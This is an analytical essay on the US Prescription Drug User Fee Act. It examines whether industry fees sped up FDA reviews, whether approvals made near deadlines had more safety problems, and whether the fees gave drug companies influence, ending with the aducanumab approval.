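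Congress set a 180-day review limit in 1962 without fees or a penalty for lateness, and the FDA seldom met it. If Olson is right about the budget increases, neither money nor a deadline had worked alone, but the combination did. Congress could in principle have created the same combination with tax money, by giving the FDA more funding for five years at a time and threatening to withdraw it.

Olson's work also offers evidence on whether the fees bought favor. Among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, larger companies and those with more experience at the FDA got faster reviews. These advantages disappeared among drugs approved in the next three years. Foreign-owned companies still got faster reviews, though by a smaller margin. If companies had been buying special treatment, the largest ones' advantage should have grown.

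### What the later fees bought

Since the late 1990s, fees have grown about sixfold after inflation, while approvals have become neither much faster nor more numerous. The FDA collected $113.1 million in 1998, by Olson's figures, and the base amount for fiscal 2025 was $1,358.8 million, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). The agency approved 53 drugs with new active ingredients in 1996. In 2025 it approved 53 novel drugs, including biologics, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, a newsletter from The FDA Group, a consulting firm. The median review time for standard drugs was already 13 months in 1998, according to GAO. Silverman (2026), in *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year*, reported that median review times in 2025 matched the FDA's goals, which for a standard drug with a new active ingredient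 would mean about 12 months from submission.

Some of the new money went to safety monitoring after approval, and some to more work on each drug. In the 1997 renewal, the FDA promised to meet companies on request during their trials. In fiscal 2001 it scheduled 1,361 meetings, compared with 101 reviews of new applications. Reviewers told GAO that a full meeting, with 17 reviewers preparing, could take 125 to 545 staff hours. Even at 125 hours each, 1,361 full meetings would have occupied more than 100 reviewers all year. Early advice could keep a company from running the wrong trial, a benefit that would not show up in approval times. But Berndt and colleagues found no appreciable effect on the length of drug development either, at least up to 2002.

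The extra work strained the staff. Between 1998 and 2000 the FDA lost an average of 10.5 percent of its medical officers a year, compared with 4.7 percent at the National Institutes of Health and 9.0 percent across the government. Its statisticians left at nearly twice the government rate, many of them probably for better pay in industry. GAO had no comparable figures from before the Act, so it could say only that the Act may have contributed to the turnover. FDA officials told GAO that reviewers were skipping training to meet the goals. Reviewers of biologics averaged 12 days of training and professional development a year, against a recommended 20. In a survey of drug and biotechnology companies, 27 percent said that reviewers' lack of expertise was impeding approvals, up from 17 percent in 1995.

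Fee income was also less steady than the workload. From 1998 to 2002 the FDA collected $57 million less than it had expected, because companies submitted fewer applications. In 2001, 32 percent of applications were exempt from the fee or had a waiver, but the FDA still had to review them. It drew on unspent fees from earlier years to keep its reviewers.

### What faster access was worth

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), a team of four economists, three of whom also worked on the approval-time study, estimated the value of the extra speed in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. They used sales data to estimate how much new drugs were worth to patients and to their makers, and how much more they were worth for arriving sooner. They found that the Act had benefited companies by $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers by $7 billion to $20 billion. In health terms, they put the combined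 gain at 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

They compared this with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm, which assumed that the Act was to blame for every drug that companies submitted under PDUFA I and II and later withdrew for safety reasons, and that those drugs had helped nobody. The estimated loss was about 56,000 years of life. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun put the benefits at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

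The estimate of harm depends on a database of side effects that patients, doctors and companies report to the FDA, and many side effects go unreported. For the painkiller Vioxx, the database yielded 1,349 deaths. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, and colleagues used a Californian health plan's records to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks. They put the fatal share at 44 percent, which implies at least 38,700 deaths. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each death meant the loss of 16.2 years of life. At that rate, more than 600,000 years of life were lost to Vioxx alone, at least twice the largest estimate of the gain.

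This doesn't prove that the Act did net harm, since the FDA might have approved Vioxx without it. But their pessimistic case is no longer an upper limit on the harm, so the harm could exceed the benefits. With Graham's numbers, the harm would cancel out the Act's benefits if the Act were responsible for between one-seventh and one-half of the deaths from Vioxx, depending on which estimates one combines.

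### Growth or a shift

While the drug reviewers multiplied, the rest of the FDA shrank by slightly more.

| | Fiscal 1992 | Fiscal 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review staff | 1,277 | 2,346 | +1,069 |
| All other FDA staff | 7,736 | 6,571 | −1,165 |
| Total staff | 9,013 | 8,917 | −96 |
| Spending on drug reviews ($ million) | 120 | 315 | +195 |
| Other spending ($ million) | 606 | 782 | +176 |

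The other staff regulated food, medical devices, generic drugs and much else. Their budget rose by about 5 percent after inflation, but Congress earmarked almost all the increases for particular programs, such as tobacco and food safety. The FDA reported that it was inspecting device manufacturers less often and did not routinely inspect makers of lower-risk devices.

FDA officials gave GAO two explanations. First, Congress ordered raises for federal employees from 1994 to 2001 without increasing the FDA's appropriation to match, and the FDA spent about $250 million covering them. Second, the FDA could not calculate its exact spending of taxpayers' money on drug reviews until the year was over, so to be safe it spent more than the minimum required by the trigger in the fee law.

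The overspending totaled about $107 million between 1993 and 2001, less than half the cost of the raises. Nearly half of it came in 1996 and 1997, when the FDA was also spending extra to meet its goals. The 1997 renewal then made that year's spending the new minimum, so the FDA had to sustain a temporary increase permanently. The trigger also forced programs outside the fee system to absorb most of the cost of the unfunded raises, which the FDA could otherwise have spread across the agency.

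The Gas Storage Office met its promises by moving money out of inspections, and the trigger pushed the FDA toward a similar shift. Fees probably don't explain the whole decline, since federal agencies in general were cutting staff in the 1990s. GAO called the reduced share for other work an "unintended effect" of maintaining adequate funding for drug reviews.

The FDA as a whole grew in later decades. It reported 18,729 full-time posts in 2023, about twice as many as in 1992. Fee programs for generic drugs and devices paid for part of that growth, so some of the activities that lost staff in the 1990s now have their own fee funding.

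### The staff cuts and shutdown of 2025

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, nearly a fifth of the agency. Fees gave those employees no legal protection, and they gave the NRC's staff none either. HHS said it would spare inspectors and the reviewers of drugs, devices and food. Fees may have made it easier to spare reviewers, because dismissing one whose salary comes from drug companies does not save taxpayers money.

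The cuts could also have made the FDA lose its fees under the trigger, if layoffs had pushed its spending of taxpayers' money on drug reviews below the minimum. *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs*, from the regulatory news service AgencyIQ, warned that the programs were in "extreme jeopardy." The FDA nevertheless determined that it had met the conditions for fiscal 2025, according to its financial report for that year.

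The FDA met most of its deadlines. It met all 10 of its review goals in fiscal 2024, according to the FDA, and 8 of 10 in fiscal 2025, on preliminary figures. An Endpoints News analysis of the 53 novel drugs approved in 2025 (summarized by The FDA Group) found that reviewers met nearly all the goal dates even as thousands of staff left. Silverman and Pham (2026) reached the same conclusion in *It's About Time*.

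These results are encouraging for drug companies, but they are early. An analysis of approved drugs leaves out applications with overdue decisions. Because a standard review takes about a year, many of the 2025 decisions were on applications the FDA began reviewing before the layoffs. Reviewers can also meet goal dates for a while by putting off work that has no deadline, as they did with training in 2000. Support functions deteriorated sooner. In the animal drug program, which has its own fees, staff departures and technical problems left the FDA with official performance data only up to September 7, more than three weeks before the fiscal year ended.

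The FDA drew on its fee reserve during the government shutdown that followed, from October 1 to November 12, 2025. Without an appropriations act, it could not collect new fees or accept new applications that required them, but it could spend fees left over from earlier years, and its reviewers kept working on the applications they already had. At the fiscal 2026 base of $1,434 million, 43 days of fee-funded work costs about $170 million. The FDA had used the reserve similarly at the start of fiscal 2023, after Congress renewed the Act only in late September. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects 'Majority' Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*, the agency had to plead with companies to pay promptly.

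The reserve did not help companies that were ready to apply in October. A 43-day wait would cost the heart drug that would sell $500 million a year nearly $60 million in sales, about 13 times the application fee. The lower maximum reserve in the agreement for fiscal 2028 to 2032 would leave the FDA less to draw on in a longer shutdown.

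## Did faster reviews let more unsafe drugs through?

The deaths from Vioxx can be blamed on the Prescription Drug User Fee Act only if a slower review would have kept the drug off the market or given it a stronger warning. Researchers can't rerun a review, so they compare groups of drugs. Several studies found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a goal date later had more safety problems than other drugs, but FDA economists dispute that result. The evidence on fast reviews in general is more mixed, and very little of it links safety problems to the fees themselves.

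Most of the studies track new boxed warnings and safety withdrawals. A boxed warning (also called a black-box warning) is the FDA's strongest and appears inside a black border on the drug's label. In a safety withdrawal, a drug leaves the market because of its risks.

### How a deadline could lead to mistakes

Without a deadline, a reviewer who has doubts about a drug can spend another month on it. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) argue in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that a deadline discourages this extra time, because the penalty for lateness comes much sooner than the penalty for error. A missed goal date appears in the FDA's performance figures for that year, and enough misses could endanger the fees that pay its staff. The harm from a hasty approval may take years to appear, and nobody may ever trace it to the review.

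The FDA settles the label's wording in the last weeks of a review, and it may also consult a committee of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, staff worried that the deadlines made them rush the final label and left too little time for outside advice. A rushed label might omit a warning that the FDA has to add later.

But a reviewer who runs out of time doesn't have to approve the drug. Sending the company a letter that lists the remaining problems also meets the deadline, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this returns the work to the company at little risk to the FDA's reputation. So a deadline should lead to mistaken approvals mainly when reviewers already lean toward approval and haven't finished checking.

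The Act also gave the FDA more reviewers. In *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, the economists Grabowski and Wang (2008) treat faster reviews and added staff as having opposite effects on safety. Suppose a 24-month review misses a serious hazard in 5 out of 100 drugs, and a 12-month review by the same staff would miss one in 8 out of 100. If the fees pay for enough extra reviewers, the 12-month review might also miss a hazard in only 5 drugs, or fewer. We can't tell from theory which effect is larger.

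### Why approvals bunch before the goal date

Comparing drugs approved before and after 1992 can't isolate the effect of the deadlines, because the FDA got fee income, new staff and goal dates at about the same time. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing drugs approved after 1992 with one another. The FDA had fee income and goal dates when it reviewed all of these drugs, but it approved only some of them just before a goal date.

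This comparison is useful only if the deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. To check this, Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, estimate the hazard of approval for each month of a review, meaning the chance that the FDA approves a drug in that month if it hasn't already. The 2012 study applied this method to 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, adjusting for the size of the FDA's drug center and for the largest companies.

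The table gives the hazard for standard drugs, relative to the study's baseline. The FDA's goal was 12 months at first and 10 after the 1997 renewal.

| Month of review | 12-month goal | 10-month goal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the goal did. Priority drugs, with a six-month goal, peaked at 17.5 in month 6, compared with 2.1 in month 4 and 1.5 in month 8. Carpenter and colleagues found no such bunching around months 10 and 12 for standard drugs submitted before 1993. The drop after month 10 under the newer goal was not statistically significant, but it's hard to think of anything about the drugs themselves that would have moved the peak by two months.

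Bunching shows that the deadlines changed the timing of approvals, but it doesn't show that anyone was careless. Drugs approved near the deadline may also differ from the rest. Suppose reviewers finish 60 simple applications by month 8 and 40 complicated ones in month 12, without rushing any of them. If 2 of the simple drugs and 4 of the complicated ones later need boxed warnings, the rates are 3 percent and 10 percent. The rate is three times as high near the deadline only because the complicated applications took longer to review.

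Researchers can adjust for some differences between drugs, such as whether a drug was the first for its disease, but they can't observe how worried the reviewers were.

### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, was the first large test. It covered drugs with new active ingredients that companies had submitted since January 1993, and compared those the FDA approved in the two months before a goal date with those approved at any other time.

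The near-deadline drugs did worse on all three of the study's measures. Their odds of a safety withdrawal (the number of drugs withdrawn divided by the number that weren't) were 5.5 times those of the other drugs, with a 95 percent range of 1.3 to 27.8. Their odds of a new boxed warning were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5), and the odds that the maker stopped selling one or more forms of the drug, such as a particular tablet strength, were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5). The ranges are very wide because few drugs had these problems. In the Harvard News Office (2008) announcement, the researchers said only that approvals so close to the deadline "might lead to unintended consequences with regard to drug safety."

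The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the study's numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug center, also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the study's data, only 88 of 314 drugs, or 28 percent, were approved at that point.

One likely reason for the gap is that Carpenter's team and the FDA counted from different dates. Carpenter's team started from a company's first submission, but the FDA sets a new goal date when it turns a drug down and the company resubmits it. A drug approved just before that second date would be near the deadline by the FDA's count but not by Carpenter's. If this explains the gap, many drugs in the comparison group had been through an extra round of review, which gave the company time to fix the problems the FDA had found. The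 study would then be comparing drugs approved on the first attempt with drugs approved after a second review, as well as hurried approvals with unhurried ones.

Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and his colleagues Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple reworked the data and wrote to the journal about errors. Carpenter admitted to some of them. "I'll frankly admit that we omitted four or five of the black box warnings," he wrote in a 151-page memo, but he said that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" as well. He also put his raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the rates before and after the correction, for drugs from 1993 to 2005:

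| | Near the deadline | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning or withdrawal, original | 14% | 3% |
| Boxed warning or withdrawal, corrected | 15% | 5% |

The correction lowered the combined odds ratio from roughly 5.3 to 3.4. The gap is still large, but it depends on very few drugs, about 13 of 88 (15 percent) in one group and 11 of 226 (5 percent) in the other. If four of those 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11 percent and 7 percent, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. This is why the two sides argued so hard about individual warnings and dates.

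### The longer analysis and a second reply

The 2012 study followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. It compared drugs for the same disease and adjusted for priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the disease, the company's record of approvals, and the year of submission. Near-deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The study's standard errors imply 95 percent ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Near-deadline drugs also drew about 70 percent more safety alerts. They were no longer significantly more likely to have a form discontinued (odds ratio 1.5).

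The team also tried to account for differences between the near-deadline drugs and the comparison group. In one version of the analysis, they matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs from the comparison group. In another, they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before 1992. The results varied somewhat, but no version showed near-deadline drugs to be significantly safer.

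The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go to an advisory committee than earlier drugs, as the hypothesis predicts. Near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely to go to one than other drugs from the same years, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of the researchers' two models.

They also estimated that each safety withdrawal was associated with 29,741 additional reports of deaths in the FDA's database of side effects, but warned that the figure was only suggestive. It's best ignored, because the same database yielded only 1,349 deaths for Vioxx.

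Nardinelli and Lanthier replied again in *Time Enough for Safety*, this time with Andreas Schick. They objected that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. In their own regressions on a cleaned data set, they found the relationship "neither robust nor statistically significant." That is a serious objection to an estimate that rests on so few events. But an estimate can lose statistical significance without falling to zero, especially with a sample this small, and two of the three critics had been defending the FDA's position since 2008.

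Nicholas Downing and colleagues, who were not part of this dispute, found some support for Carpenter in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017). They took 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA had approved from 2001 through 2010, followed them for a median of 11.7 years, and counted 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 FDA safety communications, which affected 71 of the products (32 percent). Products approved close to a goal date had 1.9 times as many of these events as others, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 3.1. This effect is smaller than Carpenter's, but the two are not strictly comparable because this count includes safety communications as well as the rarer events.

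Downing's team also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. If speed itself caused harm, those products should have had the most, though some may have been easy cases with strong evidence. A priority drug approved at its six-month deadline would belong to both this group and the near-deadline group. Multiplying the two groups' ratios gives about 0.9, so such a drug would have roughly the same risk as a drug in neither group.

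### Whether speed itself did harm

Grabowski and Wang studied 293 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved between 1992 and 2002. They counted reports of serious side effects in the year of launch and the following two years. They adjusted for sales, since a popular drug will produce more reports, and for disease area, the age and sex of patients, the drug's novelty, and whether other countries had used it first.

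Review time made no significant difference to the number of serious reports, even though the average review fell from 43 months before the Act to 19 after it for standard drugs, and from 29 to 10 for priority drugs. Novelty mattered much more. A priority drug had about 57 more serious reports a year than a standard drug with the same sales, and the average for all drugs was 60. A drug that reached the United States a year after its first launch abroad had about 20 fewer than one launched first in the United States, presumably because doctors elsewhere had already found some of the problems.

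Their finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out an increase in harm. In the main version of their model, halving the review time would raise serious reports by about 6 percent, with a range from 6 percent fewer to 19 percent more. One version of their model for deaths did find an effect. It implied that if the FDA cut a drug's review by a year, there would be 1.2 more reported deaths a year for that drug, compared with an average of 10. The researchers thought a few unusual drugs might be responsible, because the effect disappeared when they measured review time on a logarithmic scale.

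Olson's *The risk we bear* (2008) used the same kind of reports for drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and reached the opposite conclusion. Drugs with faster reviews had more serious side effects, and her estimates linked faster reviews to 11 percent more reported deaths. Grabowski and Wang argued that their results differed from her earlier work because she had not adjusted for the delay between foreign and American launches or for boxed warnings on the original label. But her 2008 study adjusted for both and still found the effect.

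The two results are closer than they look. An 11 percent increase in reported deaths from a large cut in review times is well within the range that Grabowski and Wang's data allow. Faster reviews probably had a small effect on side effects or none, and these data aren't enough to determine which.

### Safety problems before and after the Act

*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) makes the simplest comparison, between drugs approved before and after the Act. It covers the 748 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1975 and 2009. According to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, 114 of these drugs received at least one new boxed warning and 32 were withdrawn for safety reasons. After up to 16 years on the market, 26.7% of drugs approved after the Act had received such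 a warning or been withdrawn, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it.

That is about a quarter more, but the groups differ in many ways besides the Act. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs for serious illnesses, and American patients increasingly received new drugs before anyone else. The FDA also became better able to find problems. A press release on the study from PNHP, a group of doctors who campaign for national health insurance, listed shorter reviews and the FDA's greater power to require studies after approval as possible contributors to the difference.

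Sidney Wolfe, one of the researchers, also thought the industry's money was only part of the explanation. In *Worst Pills, Best Pills* (2014), he pointed to the changes in law and attitudes that accompanied it.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Drugs approved in | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues (2012) | 1993–2007 | Near-deadline approvals with others | Odds of a boxed warning 3.3 times higher |
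| Downing and colleagues (2017) | 2001–2010 | Near-deadline approvals with others | Safety events 1.9 times as frequent |
| Olson (2008) | 1990–2001 | Faster reviews with slower ones | More serious side effects |
| Grabowski and Wang (2008) | 1992–2002 | Faster reviews with slower ones | No significant difference |
| Frank and colleagues (2014) | 1975–2009 | Drugs after the Act with drugs before it | 26.7 against 21.2 problems per 100 drugs |

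Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Withdrawals are the clearest sign of failure, but they are rare. Only 12 of Grabowski and Wang's 293 drugs left the market, and five of the 12 were approved in 1997. Berndt and colleagues found that the share of drugs withdrawn had not changed under the Act, but with numbers this small, a modest rise would be easy to miss. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that a withdrawal can depend on things other than a drug's safety, and recommends boxed warnings as a measure instead.

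A steady withdrawal rate can also hide two changes that cancel out. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canada, found that about 4.2 percent of drugs approved between 1990 and 2009 were eventually withdrawn, and that the share was about the same for each five-year group. From 1998 to 2011, reports of side effects rose almost ninefold while prescriptions only doubled. If the regulator was getting better at spotting dangerous drugs but withdrawing no more of them, its reviews before approval may have become less strict.

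The Canadian figures are also a reason for caution about counting side-effect reports, as Olson did and as Grabowski and Wang did. Doctors file many of these reports voluntarily and may be more curious about side effects from a novel drug than from the fifth drug of its kind, so a surge in reports could be mistaken for a surge in harm. Both studies adjusted for novelty, but neither could observe how willing doctors were to report.

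Studies with short follow-up miss many boxed warnings, because half of the warnings in Frank's sample came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years. Grabowski and Wang followed each drug for at most three calendar years. That is long enough to study reports of side effects, which are most frequent soon after launch, but too short to capture most boxed warnings. Carpenter's 2008 study had 15 years of experience with the oldest drugs in its sample but only three with the newest. Downing's study is more informative about warnings than most of the others because its follow-up was long.

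The FDA also gained new power in 2007, after the Vioxx withdrawal, when Congress let it order companies to change their labels for safety reasons instead of having to negotiate. A drug approved in 2005 could therefore receive a boxed warning in 2009 that the FDA might not have obtained a few years earlier. This makes it harder to compare drugs from different decades, as Frank's team did, than drugs approved a few months apart. The change is less of a problem for Carpenter and Downing, because it should affect near-deadline drugs and other drugs from the same years about equally.

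### Deadlines, speed and fees

The evidence that review deadlines harmed drug safety is stronger than the evidence that faster reviews did. The timing of FDA approvals shifted when the agency changed its deadlines, and two research teams using different samples found more safety problems among drugs approved close to them. The FDA's economists may still be right that unmeasured differences between drugs explain the extra safety problems.

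In the corrected 2008 data, 13 of the 88 near-deadline drugs had boxed warnings or withdrawals. At the rate of the other drugs, about 4 would have. Even if haste caused the whole difference, it would have affected only about nine of the study's 314 drugs over 13 years. Those nine could still do a lot of harm if one were another Vioxx, but patients also gained from getting the other drugs sooner.

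Researchers could test the deadline explanation again. For applications since October 2012, the ten-month clock for drugs with new active ingredients has started 60 days after submission, which gives reviewers about two more months. If rushed reviews near the deadline caused the safety problems, drugs approved just before the deadline should have had fewer of them since the change. Boxed warnings take so long to appear that enough for a fair test are only now accumulating.

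The case that industry fees made drugs less safe is weaker still. Olson found little association between the fees themselves and side effects after adjusting for review speed. The same fee-funded agency reviewed both near-deadline drugs and other drugs, so the fees alone can't explain why one group did worse.

The FDA had a 180-day limit on reviews for thirty years before the Act introduced fees. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, though no law requires decisions then. Drugs approved in those surges later had more serious side effects, including deaths. If this pattern is due to officials rushing to finish pending work, informal deadlines can also cause harm.

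An agency can also collect fees without strictly enforcing its deadlines. In 2008 the FDA began to relax its goal dates, while companies kept paying the fees. Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug center, called the dates guidelines, and managers had permission to miss them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The fees probably had a less direct effect. If Olson's earlier study of review times is right, the FDA kept to its review goals because it could otherwise lose the fees. Paying also gave the industry a say when the FDA chose those goals, which measure only how soon the agency decides.

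## Did paying for reviews give drug companies influence over the FDA's standards?

Drug companies have a large say in how the FDA conducts its reviews, because they negotiate the deadlines, meetings and guidance that their fees pay for. Influence over how much evidence the FDA requires, or whether it approves a particular drug, would be more serious but is much harder to trace to the fees.

In 1962, Congress required companies to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that a drug works. The FDA usually took this to mean two convincing trials. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both of two trials. If a company runs two trials and the FDA accepts whichever one succeeds, the chance is about 1 in 20. Dropping the requirement for a second successful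 trial is therefore a big concession, unless other evidence makes up for it.

### Meetings, deadlines and guidance

The commitment letter for fiscal 2023 to 2027 included new types of meetings with companies, more than 200 additional review staff, and a program to improve "real-world evidence," meaning data from ordinary medical care, such as insurance claims. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article on FDA reform, industry welcomed the main items in the letter.

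Procedural changes that companies want are often good for patients too. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003) examined 15 new drugs and found that companies submitted 27 percent of their label changes in the last 14 days of the review. The proposed letter for fiscal 2028 to 2032 would have the FDA comment on labels one to two months before the goal date, a change the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports. Earlier comments would also give reviewers more time to get the warnings right.

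Some procedures affect the evidence more directly. Under the same proposal, a company could mark the plan for a decisive trial as a "pivotal protocol," and the FDA would give priority to answering its questions before the trial began, according to Arnold & Porter. Early advice can improve a trial, but it can also make later objections to the design awkward for the FDA. In February 2026 negotiators were also exchanging drafts on patient experience data, which covers how patients describe living with a disease or treatment. Industry wanted the FDA to use more of it in decisions and on labels, Eglovitch reported. In such talks, companies are bargaining over what counts as evidence, even if the legal standard of proof stays the same.

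### What Congress attached to the renewals

For *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022) read the full text of every renewal bill before 2022, along with all the public comments and meeting minutes for the 2022 renewal. They found that, besides fees, the laws had changed the evidence required for approval, faster routes to approval, industry's role in FDA decisions, what companies may tell doctors about their drugs, and when generic drugs can enter the market. They judged that most of these changes favored industry, by lowering standards, shortening reviews or involving companies more in decisions.

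The 1997 renewal is the clearest example. It allowed the FDA to approve a drug based on one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997*, several of the law's changes wrote into statute what the FDA had already started doing. In those cases, the renewal made an existing practice harder to reverse, and the idea may have come from the agency rather than the industry.

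Mitchell and colleagues argue that the FDA depends on the money, Congress must renew the law on time, and industry has to be included in the negotiations. This gives companies an opportunity to seek changes every five years. It doesn't establish that Congress would have acted differently without the fees, since companies also win changes in other laws. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which was not a fee renewal, pushed the FDA toward real-world evidence. The FDA also created accelerated approval in 1992 through its own rules, under pressure from AIDS patients.

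Some renewals also went against the industry. In 2007 Congress used one to let the FDA order new safety warnings on labels. Shorter reviews, which Mitchell and colleagues count as a gain for companies, also benefit patients if the drug works. A stricter test would look only at changes that companies alone wanted.

### The trials behind new drugs

In *Speed, Safety, and Industry Funding* (2017), Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, Harvard doctors and lawyers who study drug regulation, credited the fees with faster approvals when Congress was underfunding the FDA. According to a summary in Corporations and Health's *Growing Drug Industry Influence on FDA* (2017), they also concluded that the fees had fundamentally changed how the FDA deals with drug companies and might increase the risk of unsafe or ineffective products.

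*FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018*, a 2020 article in the medical journal JAMA, measured the evidence behind drug approvals. A pivotal trial is one of the main trials meant to prove that a drug works.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs with at least two pivotal trials | 80.6% (1995–1997) | 52.8% (2015–2017) |
| Median patients studied per drug | 774 (1995–1997) | 816 (2015–2017) |
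| New drugs with orphan status | 18% (1984–1995) | 41% (2008–2018) |

They also found that 81 percent of the new drugs approved in 2018 had used at least one program to speed up development or review. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1,355 products approved from 1980 to 2022, found that more than half had benefited from designations or pathways that did not require them to meet an unmet need or outperform existing treatments. The FDA's Andrew Kish said at the meeting Eglovitch covered in July 2025 that over half of applications since 2020 have had at least one special designation.

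The number of trials did fall, but the cause is unclear. Fees rose for most of this period, so almost anything else that rose or fell steadily would be correlated with them. The mix of drugs also changed. Suppose 90 percent of ordinary drugs have two pivotal trials, but only 40 percent of rare-disease drugs do, because there are too few patients for a second. If rare-disease drugs went from 20 to 45 percent of approvals, the overall share with two trials would fall from 80 to about 68 percent, even if the FDA treated each type of drug as before. With these invented numbers, the change in mix would explain slightly under half of the actual drop.

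The orphan drugs also count against the simple claim that companies were buying leniency with the application fee. They are exempt from that fee, so if it bought leniency, the FDA would be giving a lot of it to applicants who hadn't paid. The fee program could still give companies influence more broadly, because large companies sell both kinds of drug, bargain over the whole program, and benefit greatly from looser evidence rules for rare diseases. Evidence of that influence would have to come from the negotiations and the renewal laws, because comparing drugs that paid with drugs that didn't won't reveal it.

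### What FDA staff reported

FDA reviewers are the people most likely to notice pressure to approve a drug. In late 2002 the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services sent 52 questions to 846 FDA scientists, and about 400 replied. *FDA Scientist Survey Summary*, published by PEER, a group that supports government employees who speak out, lists results that the Inspector General's executive summary left out. Eighteen percent of respondents said they had "been pressured to approve or recommend approval" for a drug despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality. Only 17 percent thought that, to a great extent, the FDA had adequate procedures for settling scientific disagreements.

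The official summary was more reassuring, saying that 78 percent of FDA respondents were confident in the agency's decisions about whether drugs work. PEER reported that only 13 percent were completely confident in its decisions about safety. Both figures can be correct because they are about different questions. On safety, about half the staff fell between "completely" and "somewhat" confident, so either side could emphasize the results it preferred.

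Eighteen percent of 400 is about 72 people. If none of the scientists who didn't answer the survey had been pressured, the share would be about 9 percent of everyone contacted, which is still a lot for a drug regulator. But the question did not cover who applied the pressure, or whether the FDA went on to approve the drug. An earlier Public Citizen report on FDA doctors' views asked for better protection from pressure by Congress, the FDA's own senior staff and industry, the only one of the three that pays the fees.

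Staff complained more directly about a lack of time. Among those with at least five years at the agency, 40 percent told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it had become harder to do in-depth reviews. Of all respondents, 58 percent said six months was too short for a priority review. In interviews, reviewers said they did not believe they were ignoring key data to meet review-time goals. The Inspector General did not judge whether the FDA's decisions were right.

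In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed nearly 6,000 FDA scientists, and about one in six replied. Eighteen percent of respondents said someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information or their conclusions. About 60 percent knew of cases in which commercial interests had inappropriately tried to change an FDA decision, and 61 percent knew of cases in which political appointees had interfered. With so few replies, scientists with a grievance are probably overrepresented. Neither survey has a counterpart from before 1992, so they can't show whether pressure grew after companies began paying for reviews.

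### The approval of aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. After analyzing more data, it announced that one trial had succeeded. In that trial, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than the placebo group. About a third of patients on the high dose had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms.

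Biogen completed its application in July 2020. In November the FDA asked its outside advisers whether they could treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes. The FDA's statisticians were also opposed, while its clinical reviewers were in favor. The agency extended the goal date from March 7 to June 7, 2021, and approved the drug on the new date.

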